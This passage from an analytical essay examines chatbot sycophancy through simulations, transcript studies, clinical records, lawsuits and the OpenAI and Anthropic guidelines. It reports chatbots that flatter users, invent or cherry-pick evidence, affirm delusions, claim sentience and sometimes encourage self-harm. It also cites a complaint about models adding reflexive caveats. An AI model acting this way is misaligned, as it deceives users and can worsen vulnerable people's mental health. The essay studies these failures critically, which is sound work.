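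When Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team about the psychological harm, he got instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it stored. After he objected, he received general advice about the mistakes chatbots make. He sent more excerpts, but again nobody addressed the details.

Adler also took a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages and ran classifiers on them that OpenAI had developed with MIT to detect this sort of behaviour. According to Futurism, more than 85% of the messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique. Adler argues that OpenAI could have caught the problem with its own tools. That seems fair, but OpenAI would also need the rates for ordinary conversations to decide what rate should trigger a warning, since a chatbot may also often agree with someone who only wants help with a spreadsheet.

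OpenAI had withdrawn its flattering GPT-4o update by the end of April, so the update alone can't explain a spiral that took place in May. OpenAI said in response to Adler's findings that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

### A spiral without careless reasoning

It is tempting to conclude that people in spirals reason badly. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested this idea by simulating a user who makes no errors of logic. The user is unsure about a single yes-or-no fact, for example whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation they are safe, but she starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

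1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the falsehood.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports it honestly. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion it has just heard, and invents evidence if it has to.
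4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

She assumes that the chatbot is impartial. A report that vaccines are dangerous is then 3/5 likely if they are dangerous and 2/5 likely if they are safe, so it multiplies her odds by $\frac{3/5}{2/5} = 1.5$. A report in the other direction divides them by the same amount. If $n$ is the number of reports for the falsehood minus the number against it, her odds are

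$$\frac{P(\text{false belief})}{P(\text{truth})} = 1.5^{\,n}$$

| Net reports for the falsehood | Odds | Confidence in the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 11.4 to 1 | 92% |
| 9 | 38.4 to 1 | 97% |
| 12 | 129.7 to 1 | 99% |

An undecided user becomes more than 99% confident in a claim after receiving only 12 more messages that support it than oppose it. No single message is strong evidence, and the chatbot isn't trying to persuade her of anything in particular. But if the first few messages happen to favour the falsehood, she will voice it more often, and the chatbot will then support it more often.

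Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every level of sycophancy, from a chatbot that never panders to one that always does, in steps of 10%. They called a conversation a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99% confident of the falsehood. This hardly ever happened with a chatbot that never pandered. It happened in half of the conversations with one that always pandered, because the outcome depended on which opinion the user voiced first. Pandering in just 10% of responses raised the rate significantly.

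Another simulated chatbot invented evidence at random, regardless of what the user had said. It also caused spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every level. So in this model, inventing evidence is harmful, and following the user makes it worse.

### Truthful chatbots and wary users

Stopping a chatbot from making things up may not be enough to keep it from strengthening false beliefs. Chandra and colleagues simulated a sycophantic chatbot that could report only true evidence but could choose which piece to report. Spirals into false belief were less common than when the chatbot could make things up, but even at 10% sycophancy they remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

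Suppose the user says that vaccines are dangerous. The truthful chatbot can support her unless both pieces of evidence point the other way, which happens 36% of the time (3/5 × 3/5). It can therefore support her 64% of the time, although only 40% of the evidence supports her claim. If it always panders, its next message is more likely to strengthen her belief than to weaken it once she is more than about 71% confident of the falsehood. Hearing three more reports for the falsehood than against it is enough to make her that confident.

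The size of the difference can be calculated from the same settings. The figures in the table are for a conversation with no time limit, so they are somewhat higher than they would be with a limit of 100 rounds.

| How often the chatbot panders | Users who spiral if it may invent evidence | Users who spiral if it reports only truths |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Half the time | 31% | 6% |
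| Always | 50% | 15% |

Another remedy is to warn people. Chandra and colleagues gave the simulated user full knowledge of how a sycophantic chatbot works but left her to infer how often this one pandered. Her risk was much lower. However, a chatbot that could invent evidence still put her at significantly higher risk than an impartial one if it pandered between 10% and 50% of the time. When it pandered more often than that, the pandering became obvious and she stopped trusting it.

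With a wary user, the chatbot that presented only selected facts caused more spirals into false belief than the one that invented evidence. Selecting facts leaves fewer statistical traces than inventing them, so it was harder for the user to detect.

Still, the wary user's risk can't be large, because people who are justifiably 99% sure are wrong only about 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, if she starts at even odds and understands the chatbot correctly, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood is at most about 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. The alarming rates apply only to the user who wrongly believes that the chatbot is impartial. That user reasons ideally from a false starting assumption, so the paper's title is a little stronger than its results.

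Chandra and colleagues argue that even small risks matter when so many people use chatbots, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. They also note that Brooks came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy and continued to spiral. So did Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who became convinced that he was living in a false universe. Evidently, real people can know about sycophancy and still fail to discount it the way the simulated user does.

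### How realistic is the simulated user?

Some of the model's assumptions make a spiral easier than it is in real life. Few people start out 50% sure, as the model assumes, that they have discovered a new mathematics. Someone who gives such an idea a 1 in 1,000 chance would need 29 net messages instead of 12. She would also voice the idea in only one round in a thousand, so the chatbot would rarely have a chance to support it. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a more sceptical user would spiral less often. The model is therefore better at explaining how a suspicion grows once someone takes it seriously than how an outlandish idea first arises.

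The simulated user also treats every message as new evidence. A sensible person gives the fiftieth reassurance less weight than the first, and may distrust chatbots on medical questions. A stubborn person who ignores the chatbot would do better than this ideal user, so Chandra and colleagues aren't quite right to describe her as an upper limit on how well people could resist.

Other assumptions in the model make a spiral less likely. The simulated user has no wish for the belief to be true, whereas Brooks would presumably have liked to be a great mathematician. The simulated chatbot also never suggests a new idea or becomes more agreeable as the conversation gets longer.

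The model also leaves out everything outside the conversation, such as friends and books. Using the same numbers, an honest piece of outside evidence would point to the truth 60% of the time and away from it 40%, so on average it would move the user a fifth of a step towards the truth. An invented message that supports her false belief moves her a whole step the other way. She would need five pieces of outside evidence, on average, to cancel each such message, and someone who talks to a chatbot for 14 hours a day is unlikely to get them.

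### Transcripts from 19 users

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied real spirals using chat transcripts from 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Many of these people came through a support group. The transcripts contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o.

The researchers drew up a list of 28 features, such as a user expressing a delusional belief or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to check every message for these features.

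Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots implied they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. More than 80% of chatbot messages had at least one marker of sycophancy. When each user counts equally, the figure is more than 70%.

The figure for sycophancy overstates the problem, because one of the most common markers was summarising what the user had just said, which a good counsellor also does. The claims of grand significance are harder to excuse. Moore and colleagues often saw a chatbot rephrase and extend an idea, then tell the user that it was unique and had great implications. Chandra and colleagues' model would not capture this escalation, because its chatbot only supports the user's own opinion.

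Moore and colleagues found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. When either side declared romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. Such declarations may keep people talking, but people already attached to a chatbot probably also make more of them and talk longer. The researchers say their data can't separate these explanations.

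The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts about other people in 82 messages, and the paper contains two different figures for how often the chatbots encouraged these thoughts, a third of the time and 17% of the time.

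We can't estimate how common spirals are from these 19 people. They volunteered because something had gone wrong, and the researchers left out transcripts without signs of delusion. The study also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the chatbots were more sycophantic in these conversations than in other people's.

The counting is imprecise too. On a sample of 560 labels, Gemini matched the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time, and the humans didn't always agree with one another. Two researchers read all 133 messages that Gemini had flagged as violent and accepted only 82. On whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, Gemini agreed with the humans barely more often than chance. The broad pattern is probably sound, since the researchers read the transcripts themselves, but small differences between the percentages mean little.

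### How many people are affected?

Estimates of the scale of this problem differ enormously because they measure different things. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 cases when Chandra and colleagues wrote their paper. That total depends on who hears of the project and wants to talk to it.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 560,000 people. Georgetown Law objects that OpenAI didn't describe its method in detail and that OpenAI warned later figures might not be comparable. Santa Clara University quotes Adler's broader complaint that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that makes them look good.

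If the figure is right, it tells us how many people each week may need a chatbot to respond carefully, not how many ChatGPT has harmed. About 1 person in 300 has schizophrenia, so a service with hundreds of millions of users would receive many delusional messages even if it never made anyone worse.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for conversations in which a chatbot might weaken users' grip on reality or their independent judgement. The risk was severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but severe cases were more common when the subject was personal, such as a relationship. Some chatbots emphatically confirmed stories of persecution or told users they had a grand identity. Users rated these riskier conversations higher than others, so a company that trains its chatbot on user ratings may be rewarding such responses.

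The newest clinical figures come from *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), 215,712 patients received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers classified 28 of them, or 0.013%, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use.

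This is very likely an undercount. The preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* explains that the researchers searched the notes for words such as "ChatGPT". They could find a patient only if a clinician had asked about chatbots or the patient had mentioned one, and somebody had written it down. Moore and colleagues cite a similar study in Denmark, which found 38 patients whose notes suggested a chatbot may have played a harmful part.

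### Cause, amplifier or subject?

The Vanderbilt study is more useful for understanding possible causes. Three raters judged the chatbot's role in each of 28 cases. They found that it made existing symptoms worse in 64% of cases and was the subject of the delusion in 21%. They rarely found that it had set off new symptoms.

That is some evidence against the idea that chatbots commonly make healthy people psychotic. But 61% of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis and may have had no diagnosis when they started talking to the chatbot. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people in a first episode are vulnerable because their experiences are new and confusing, and they are "hungry for answers".

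Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded use of a chatbot. People with psychosis have long built the technology of their time into their delusions; a 1919 paper describes patients who believed an "influencing machine" was controlling them. A delusion about ChatGPT is therefore not enough to show that ChatGPT contributed to it.

Of the 28 cases linked to chatbot use, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers note that this model was known for sycophancy. If the cases had been spread evenly over the period, about 16 would have come after the release. But far more people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians were more likely to ask about them, so the timing is weak evidence about GPT-4o in particular. The raters also used a scale that nobody has clinically validated, and all the patients came from one medical centre.

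Individual case reports show how hard it is to separate a chatbot's effect from other causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with drug-induced mania. In excerpts from his conversations, a chatbot appears to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice. The drugs may have started the episode, but the chatbot could have prolonged it or made him less willing to accept treatment.

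*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who had improved only slightly after six weeks of medication for a first episode of psychosis. By then, he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot may have worked against the treatment, or he may have turned to it because he was still unwell.

The chatbot's part in this loop is easier to test than the user's, because researchers can send the messages themselves. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* summarises a study in which all three versions of ChatGPT often responded inappropriately, or only partly appropriately, to messages with signs of psychosis. GPT-5 did better than the free version, which most people use.

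No experiment has tested the whole loop in people at risk, and it would be unethical to try to give them delusions. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The paper applies the right standard for a causal claim in medicine, but its conclusion is not evidence that chatbots are safe. In the transcripts, chatbots support delusions at length, and psychiatrists have reason to think that uncritical support makes delusions worse. Most likely, chatbots sometimes amplify a developing illness and, much less often, contribute to a false belief in someone with no known illness, like Brooks. No one knows how often either happens.

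### The lawsuits

Courts are now considering some of the same questions. In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. By October 2026 there were dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

In one lawsuit, filed in July, Michael Lines alleges that ChatGPT drew him into a religious mania that ended in a suicide attempt. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) reports that in his logs ChatGPT persisted even after he said he was worried he was delusional. Other plaintiffs were already ill. Carroll's *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (2026) describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. An existing diagnosis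 makes it harder to tell what the chatbot caused, but it doesn't excuse a response that made the person worse.

Governments have also sued OpenAI, including Florida in June 2026 and British Columbia in September. On 14 October, eight more American states filed separate suits that share much of their text. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They allege that it can reinforce delusions, and they want changes to the product as well as damages and civil penalties.

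OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. Nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims in parallel (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). California has combined many of the private suits there into one coordinated proceeding, and four more suits filed on the same day are expected to join it.

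In their lawsuits, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they weren't. A court could accept that claim without deciding whether ChatGPT has ever caused psychosis. The complaints are one side's account until courts test them, but the chat logs quoted in some of them are themselves evidence.

### Chatbots built for therapy

Some people also get better with a chatbot's help. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers designed for therapy, in American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Users' symptoms fell significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. In a separate study, people struggled to tell a chatbot's written responses from a therapist's, and rated the chatbot's as more empathetic.

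The trial is stronger evidence of benefit than any yet available of harm, because participants were randomly assigned to the chatbot or a waiting list. But a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, and the trial doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist. It also was not designed to treat people with delusions. In other research that Moore and colleagues cite, chatbots in therapy-like conversations sometimes encouraged delusional thinking.

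A person with depression and a person with a growing delusion may both need sympathy, but they don't need the same degree of agreement. Therapists who treat psychosis acknowledge the patient's distress while helping them test the belief behind it. A chatbot could do the same for the woman who suspects her colleagues by acknowledging her fear of losing her job, asking what else might explain the meeting, and suggesting that she talk to someone who knows the office.

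## Do people want a chatbot that agrees with them?

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice don't become deluded, but they may still get the wrong kind of support. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked AI for advice about relationships. People tend to rate agreeable advice highly, but that doesn't settle whether they want agreement, since someone like Daniel may want it on the evening of a quarrel and want something else a week later.

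### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, on three kinds of message:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had also answered.
- 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used, all by people whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong.
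- 6,560 statements about possibly harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

In one Reddit post, someone said they had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because the park had no bins. The top reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of the forum cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. The paper's best-known figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported this as "49 percent more likely", but the 49 is almost certainly a difference in percentage points.

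People endorsed the user's action in 39% of the requests for advice, and the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from that figure. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reads the labels as percentage points, from 38 for the least agreeable model to 55 for the most. The average was 48 points, which puts the models at 87%. A 48% increase on 39% would give 58%, which is lower than the least agreeable model's rate. For the forum posts, the human figure is 0% and the models' is 51%, a difference that can't be expressed as a percentage increase. Stanford University (2026) explains that the figure of 49 covers both the requests for advice and the forum posts, and the average of 48 and 51, weighted by the number of messages, is 49.

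On requests for advice, the models' endorsement rate was more than twice the human rate. But this rate counts only responses that took a clear position, which made up fewer than a third of a typical model's responses. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also calculated explicit endorsements as a share of all responses. By that measure, two small models endorsed users less often than people did, but the other nine still endorsed them more often.

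The forum result is weaker evidence of partiality than it looks. The models had to choose between two verdicts, and every poster was at fault, so a model choosing at random would have sided with the poster half the time. The 51% average could therefore reflect poor judgement as much as partiality. Individual models ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, so some clearly leaned towards the poster and others didn't.

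All these models date from 2025 or earlier. In a 2026 Anthropic study that Willison quotes, Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, unusually high rates among the subjects studied. The two studies used different messages and measures, so their figures don't show whether newer models are better.

### What agreement does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum, then read a response that either took their side or didn't. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some used a chatbot that had been told to treat their actions as justified, and the rest used one told to treat them as unjustified.

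The table shows how ratings on a seven-point scale differed between people who received agreement and people who received disapproval.

| | Imagined dispute, warm or impersonal style | Imagined dispute, adviser described as human or AI | Real dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

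Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving response, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one.

Whether the responses were warm or impersonal in style made no significant difference to these effects. Participants trusted a response less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. The agreeable responses were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their effect. If Daniel's chatbot does the same, he will hear little about why the dinner mattered to his mother.

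Participants in the live chats preferred the agreeable chatbot. They rated the quality of its responses 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. These differences are modest, given that the other chatbot had instructions to treat participants' behaviour as "morally unacceptable". Judging by these figures, participants still rated the quality of the critical chatbot's responses at about 5 out of 7, so many people seem willing to hear that they were wrong.

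People may find a judgement of their whole character harder to accept. Former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin said developers deliberately trained a model to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personality, The Decoder reports.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they can't show how much agreement raised people's confidence and how much disapproval lowered it. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral responses as approval. When they gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversations from the live chats, both models endorsed users about as often as the agreeable chatbot did, so it was a fair stand-in for products people were using in 2025.

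PsyPost reports that other researchers ran a series of experiments on political issues such as gun control. Two of the experiments compared a chatbot without special instructions with a sycophantic one and a disagreeable one. The researchers found that sycophantic chatbots inflated people's belief that they were better than average. The third experiment separated chatbots that supplied facts from those that only validated or disagreed, because one-sided facts may persuade people differently from praise.

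Less willingness to apologise isn't always a bad outcome, either. Cheng and colleagues chose ambiguous conflicts for the live chats, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also measured intentions straight after one conversation, and didn't check later whether anyone's quarrel lasted longer.

### What people missed when GPT-4o went

People's reactions to losing a chatbot are also evidence of what they want. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model whose flattery had caused trouble in April, with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default. But many users were upset to lose GPT-4o and organised on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. VentureBeat reports that they valued its conversational tone, emotional responsiveness and consistency, both for everyday tasks and for personal support. OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers,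 according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

About six months after bringing GPT-4o back, OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove the model from ChatGPT in 15 days. It explained that it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as "creative ideation" elsewhere and preferred the model's style and warmth. TechRadar reports that OpenAI thought its newer models had dealt with most of these concerns, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI told users it knew that losing the model would be frustrating. According to ITPro, the company had used what it learned from GPT-4o to set the tone of later models.

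This didn't satisfy everyone. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to recreate the model for themselves. OpenAI kept the original available to software developers through its programming interface.

Several of the objectors' reasons for wanting to keep the model have nothing to do with flattery. A novelist who has spent a year learning how a model responds can no longer use that knowledge once the model is withdrawn, even if its replacement is better on average. Warmth also doesn't require agreement, since a chatbot can be kind to a bereaved person without saying anything false. And someone who has few people to talk to may reasonably value a conversation that reliably makes the evening easier.

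These reasons still matter, because 0.1% of hundreds of millions of users is hundreds of thousands of people. The model had also come back only for paying customers, so its share among those who could choose it was higher.

However, people can sincerely value a model that is bad for them. GPT-4o wrote most of the chatbot messages in the transcripts that Moore and colleagues collected from people who reported psychological harm. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to sound warm made them more likely to affirm false beliefs, so warmth may be hard to separate from agreement in practice. A psychologist in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article attributes the difficulty of letting go to "feel-good hormones". That may be right, but the same is true of friendship, and it doesn't show whether the attachment did people any good.

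The campaign is good evidence that some users strongly preferred GPT-4o to its successor. It doesn't show what they would have chosen if OpenAI had offered the same warmth and consistency without the flattery.

### Four things a person may want

"What the user wants" can refer to four different things:

- The *momentary preference* is for the response that pleases the user most as they read it. A thumbs-up rating mostly measures this.
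- The *reflective preference* is for the response they would choose if they had the relevant information and time to think.
- The user's *interests* are what would make their life go better, whether or not they would ever choose it.
- The *instruction* is what they asked the chatbot to do.

For a recipe or a spelling correction, one response usually satisfies all four. They come apart in the three invented cases below.

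| | Pleases now | Endorsed on reflection | Serves the person's interests | Instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A widow wonders whether she should have called the ambulance sooner | "Nothing would have helped." | Possibly the truth, but not tonight | Comfort, sleep and company | "Just listen." |
| A woman has left the rent out of her plan for a café | Praise for the plan | A warning before she signs the lease | The same warning | "Make this sound convincing." |
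| A man wants the chatbot to play a partner who always takes his side | Staying in character | Staying in character, within limits | Depends on what the game replaces | "Never break character." |

The chatbot can follow the widow's instruction without being sycophantic, because her loss warrants sympathy. It is harder to respond well if she asks directly whether an earlier call would have saved her husband. "Nothing would have helped" may be false, and a list of survival rates would be accurate but cruel. The chatbot could comfort her truthfully, for example by saying that she is judging herself by what she learned afterwards. It is hard to predict whether she would want the full medical answer later, since some people need to know and others never want to.

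The café is the easiest case. The woman asked only for better wording, but she wants the plan to sound convincing because she wants the café to succeed, so she would almost certainly want to hear about the rent. If she still wants to go ahead after hearing the warning, the decision is hers, and the chatbot can help her write the plan. Repeating the warning in every response would not help any of the four.

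The flattery in the role-play deceives nobody as long as the man knows it is a game, even though it looks like pure sycophancy. He may also have thought about his instruction more carefully than any developer has. But if he asks the character whether to resign from his real job, there is a problem, because he gave the instruction for the fiction and it isn't clear that he meant it to cover advice he might act on. The chatbot could briefly step out of character to ask whether he did, which would annoy him for a moment but let him decide.

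Developers can easily measure momentary preferences and instructions, but reflective preferences take time, and interests require a judgement about what is good for someone. One partial solution is to ask users about a conversation again some weeks later. The Decoder notes that in Anthropic's study of conversations that might weaken users' judgement, people rated the problematic ones positively "initially", which suggests that ratings depend on when people are asked. But the later answer isn't necessarily better, because a person may regret good advice that they followed badly.

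### The argument for resisting the preference

These distinctions help in assessing the argument that developers should resist users' preference for agreement. Cheng and colleagues make most of this argument, which can be set out in five premises and a conclusion:

1. People tend to prefer agreement, even when it is unwarranted.
2. Unwarranted agreement often harms the user or someone else.
3. Users can't easily protect themselves from it.
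4. Companies gain by giving users what they prefer, so competition won't solve the problem.
5. A company that can foresee such harm, and can reduce it at a reasonable cost, should do so.
6. Developers should therefore resist users' preference for agreement when they train their models.

People tend to prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, but the preference was modest in Cheng and colleagues' experiments and varied between the preference datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined. Even a modest preference can have a large effect if training amplifies it.

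The second premise needs the most additional evidence. One conversation can make people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise, but studies have not shown how often this damages relationships. Severe psychological harm would support the premise more strongly, but nobody knows how common it is.

The third has better support. Participants called the agreeable chatbot objective or unbiased in 7% of their written comments and the disapproving one in 8%, so they didn't seem to notice the difference. People who thought their adviser was objective were also more strongly influenced. However, warning people that the AI tends to take their side might work better than telling them only that a response comes from an AI.

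Cheng and colleagues use the fourth premise to argue for regulation, such as compulsory tests of a model's behaviour before release. Companies do face commercial pressure to make chatbots flattering, but they also have commercial reasons to limit flattery. OpenAI withdrew its April update within days, and it now faces lawsuits that accuse it of making ChatGPT too agreeable.

The argument's fifth premise could require developers to stop rewarding unwarranted agreement, or to go further and reward disagreement, depending on what "resist" means. Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, complains that models from OpenAI and Anthropic now add caveats and small objections even when the answer is simply yes. Horn wonders whether efforts to avoid sycophancy caused this, but considers it less bad than GPT-4o's flattery. This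 is one user's impression, but it illustrates the risk of rewarding disagreement. The argument supports removing the reward for unwarranted agreement, but not rewarding disagreement for its own sake.

### Autonomy, paternalism and culture

One objection is that adults are entitled to decide what kind of conversation they have. A writer who wants only encouragement after a bad day understands what they're asking for. In a statement about the principles behind its rules, OpenAI makes the related point that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people.

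One reply is that developers can't avoid choosing how a chatbot treats people. Training it on thumbs-up ratings is one such choice, and most users never agreed to it. Another reply is that people need information to make a choice. The woman with the café hasn't chosen to risk her savings if nobody has mentioned the rent. These replies justify making candour the default, but not refusing the writer's request for encouragement. A chatbot can encourage the writer by picking out what is good in a draft, without claiming that a weak chapter is brilliant.

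Paternalism means overriding or steering someone's choices for their own good. The worry here is that a company would substitute its view of users' interests for theirs, usually after seeing only a few paragraphs about their lives. The people who lost GPT-4o had reason to see the change as paternalistic if anyone told them the new model was healthier for them. OpenAI, however, mostly said it was retiring old models so it could concentrate on the ones most people use.

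This objection doesn't apply to the whole argument, because agreement can harm people outside the conversation. If a chatbot encourages Daniel to avoid his family, his mother and brother are harmed too, and considering them isn't paternalism towards Daniel. Withholding unfounded praise isn't paternalistic either, just as a friend who won't call a bad poem good hasn't restricted the poet. The objection has more force when a company removes a product or ends a role-play that an informed adult wants to continue, so the company then needs stronger evidence of harm.

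The third objection is that people in different cultures disagree about what deserves agreement. They differ, for example, about how bluntly to criticise, who should apologise first, and whether a shift at work excuses missing a mother's seventieth birthday. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their participants probably reflect dominant American norms, and that their forum verdicts may reflect the biases of one community. They got similar results when they used judgements from online workers instead, but those judgements don't cover the range of views worldwide.

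The strength of this objection depends on the subject. It has little force for practical facts, such as the café's rent being due, which don't change with culture. A chatbot can also adapt its tone to local custom, giving one user a direct warning and another a tactful question. Moral verdicts are harder, since a model trained to match an American forum would apply that forum's standards to families elsewhere. A chatbot can often avoid giving a verdict by describing how the other person might see the matter, which the agreeable responses in Cheng and colleagues' experiments tended not to do. But avoiding a verdict is also partly a cultural choice, because some people expect an adviser to give a clear ruling.

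### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies have published documents that deal with this problem. OpenAI's is the *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version dated 29 October 2026 that rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change.

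*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities, and that one which privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgement with its own. OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might respond to information they lack, or to a chance to think, and raise those points when appropriate, for instance by mentioning that they could regret sending an angry email. It should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

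OpenAI lets the reflective preference inform the conversation but not override the instruction, so the model would tell the woman about the rent and then help with her plan. OpenAI's value of human agency supports this approach. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes that value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The value of care includes following relevant social and professional norms, which leaves some room for cultural difference.

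The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude addresses many of the same issues. It asks Claude to look beyond the immediate request to the person's deeper goals and long-term wellbeing, while respecting their right to make their own decisions. It tells Claude not to be sycophantic, tell white lies, or encourage reliance that the person wouldn't endorse on reflection. One of its examples closely resembles the widow's case. If someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently, Claude shouldn't simply claim that nothing would have helped. It can point out that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time.

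Neither company treats ordinary role-play as dishonest, but Anthropic also wants Claude to break character if the role-play seems to be harming the user's wellbeing. This gives the user's interests a more direct role than the passage Mowshowitz quotes, in which the model helps the user reflect. If the man with the devoted partner had thought it over and still wanted no interruptions, Claude would probably have more reason to interrupt him than OpenAI's model would. Both models would have to judge from the conversation alone whether the role-play was replacing time with other people or was just a way to spend an evening.

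Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic emphasises character and virtue, and that this difference has, if anything, grown. In the new *Model Spec*, OpenAI dropped sections instructing the model to love humanity and be curious, which it classed as style guidance. Mowshowitz regrets this because he thinks loving humanity isn't a matter of style.

These documents set out aims that a model may not meet. Constantin reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the *Model Spec*. Mowshowitz criticises many of the *Model Spec*'s new examples because the right answer is obvious for several reasons, so neither a reader nor a model can learn from the examples what to do when the values conflict.

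## What reduces unwanted adaptation, and at what cost?

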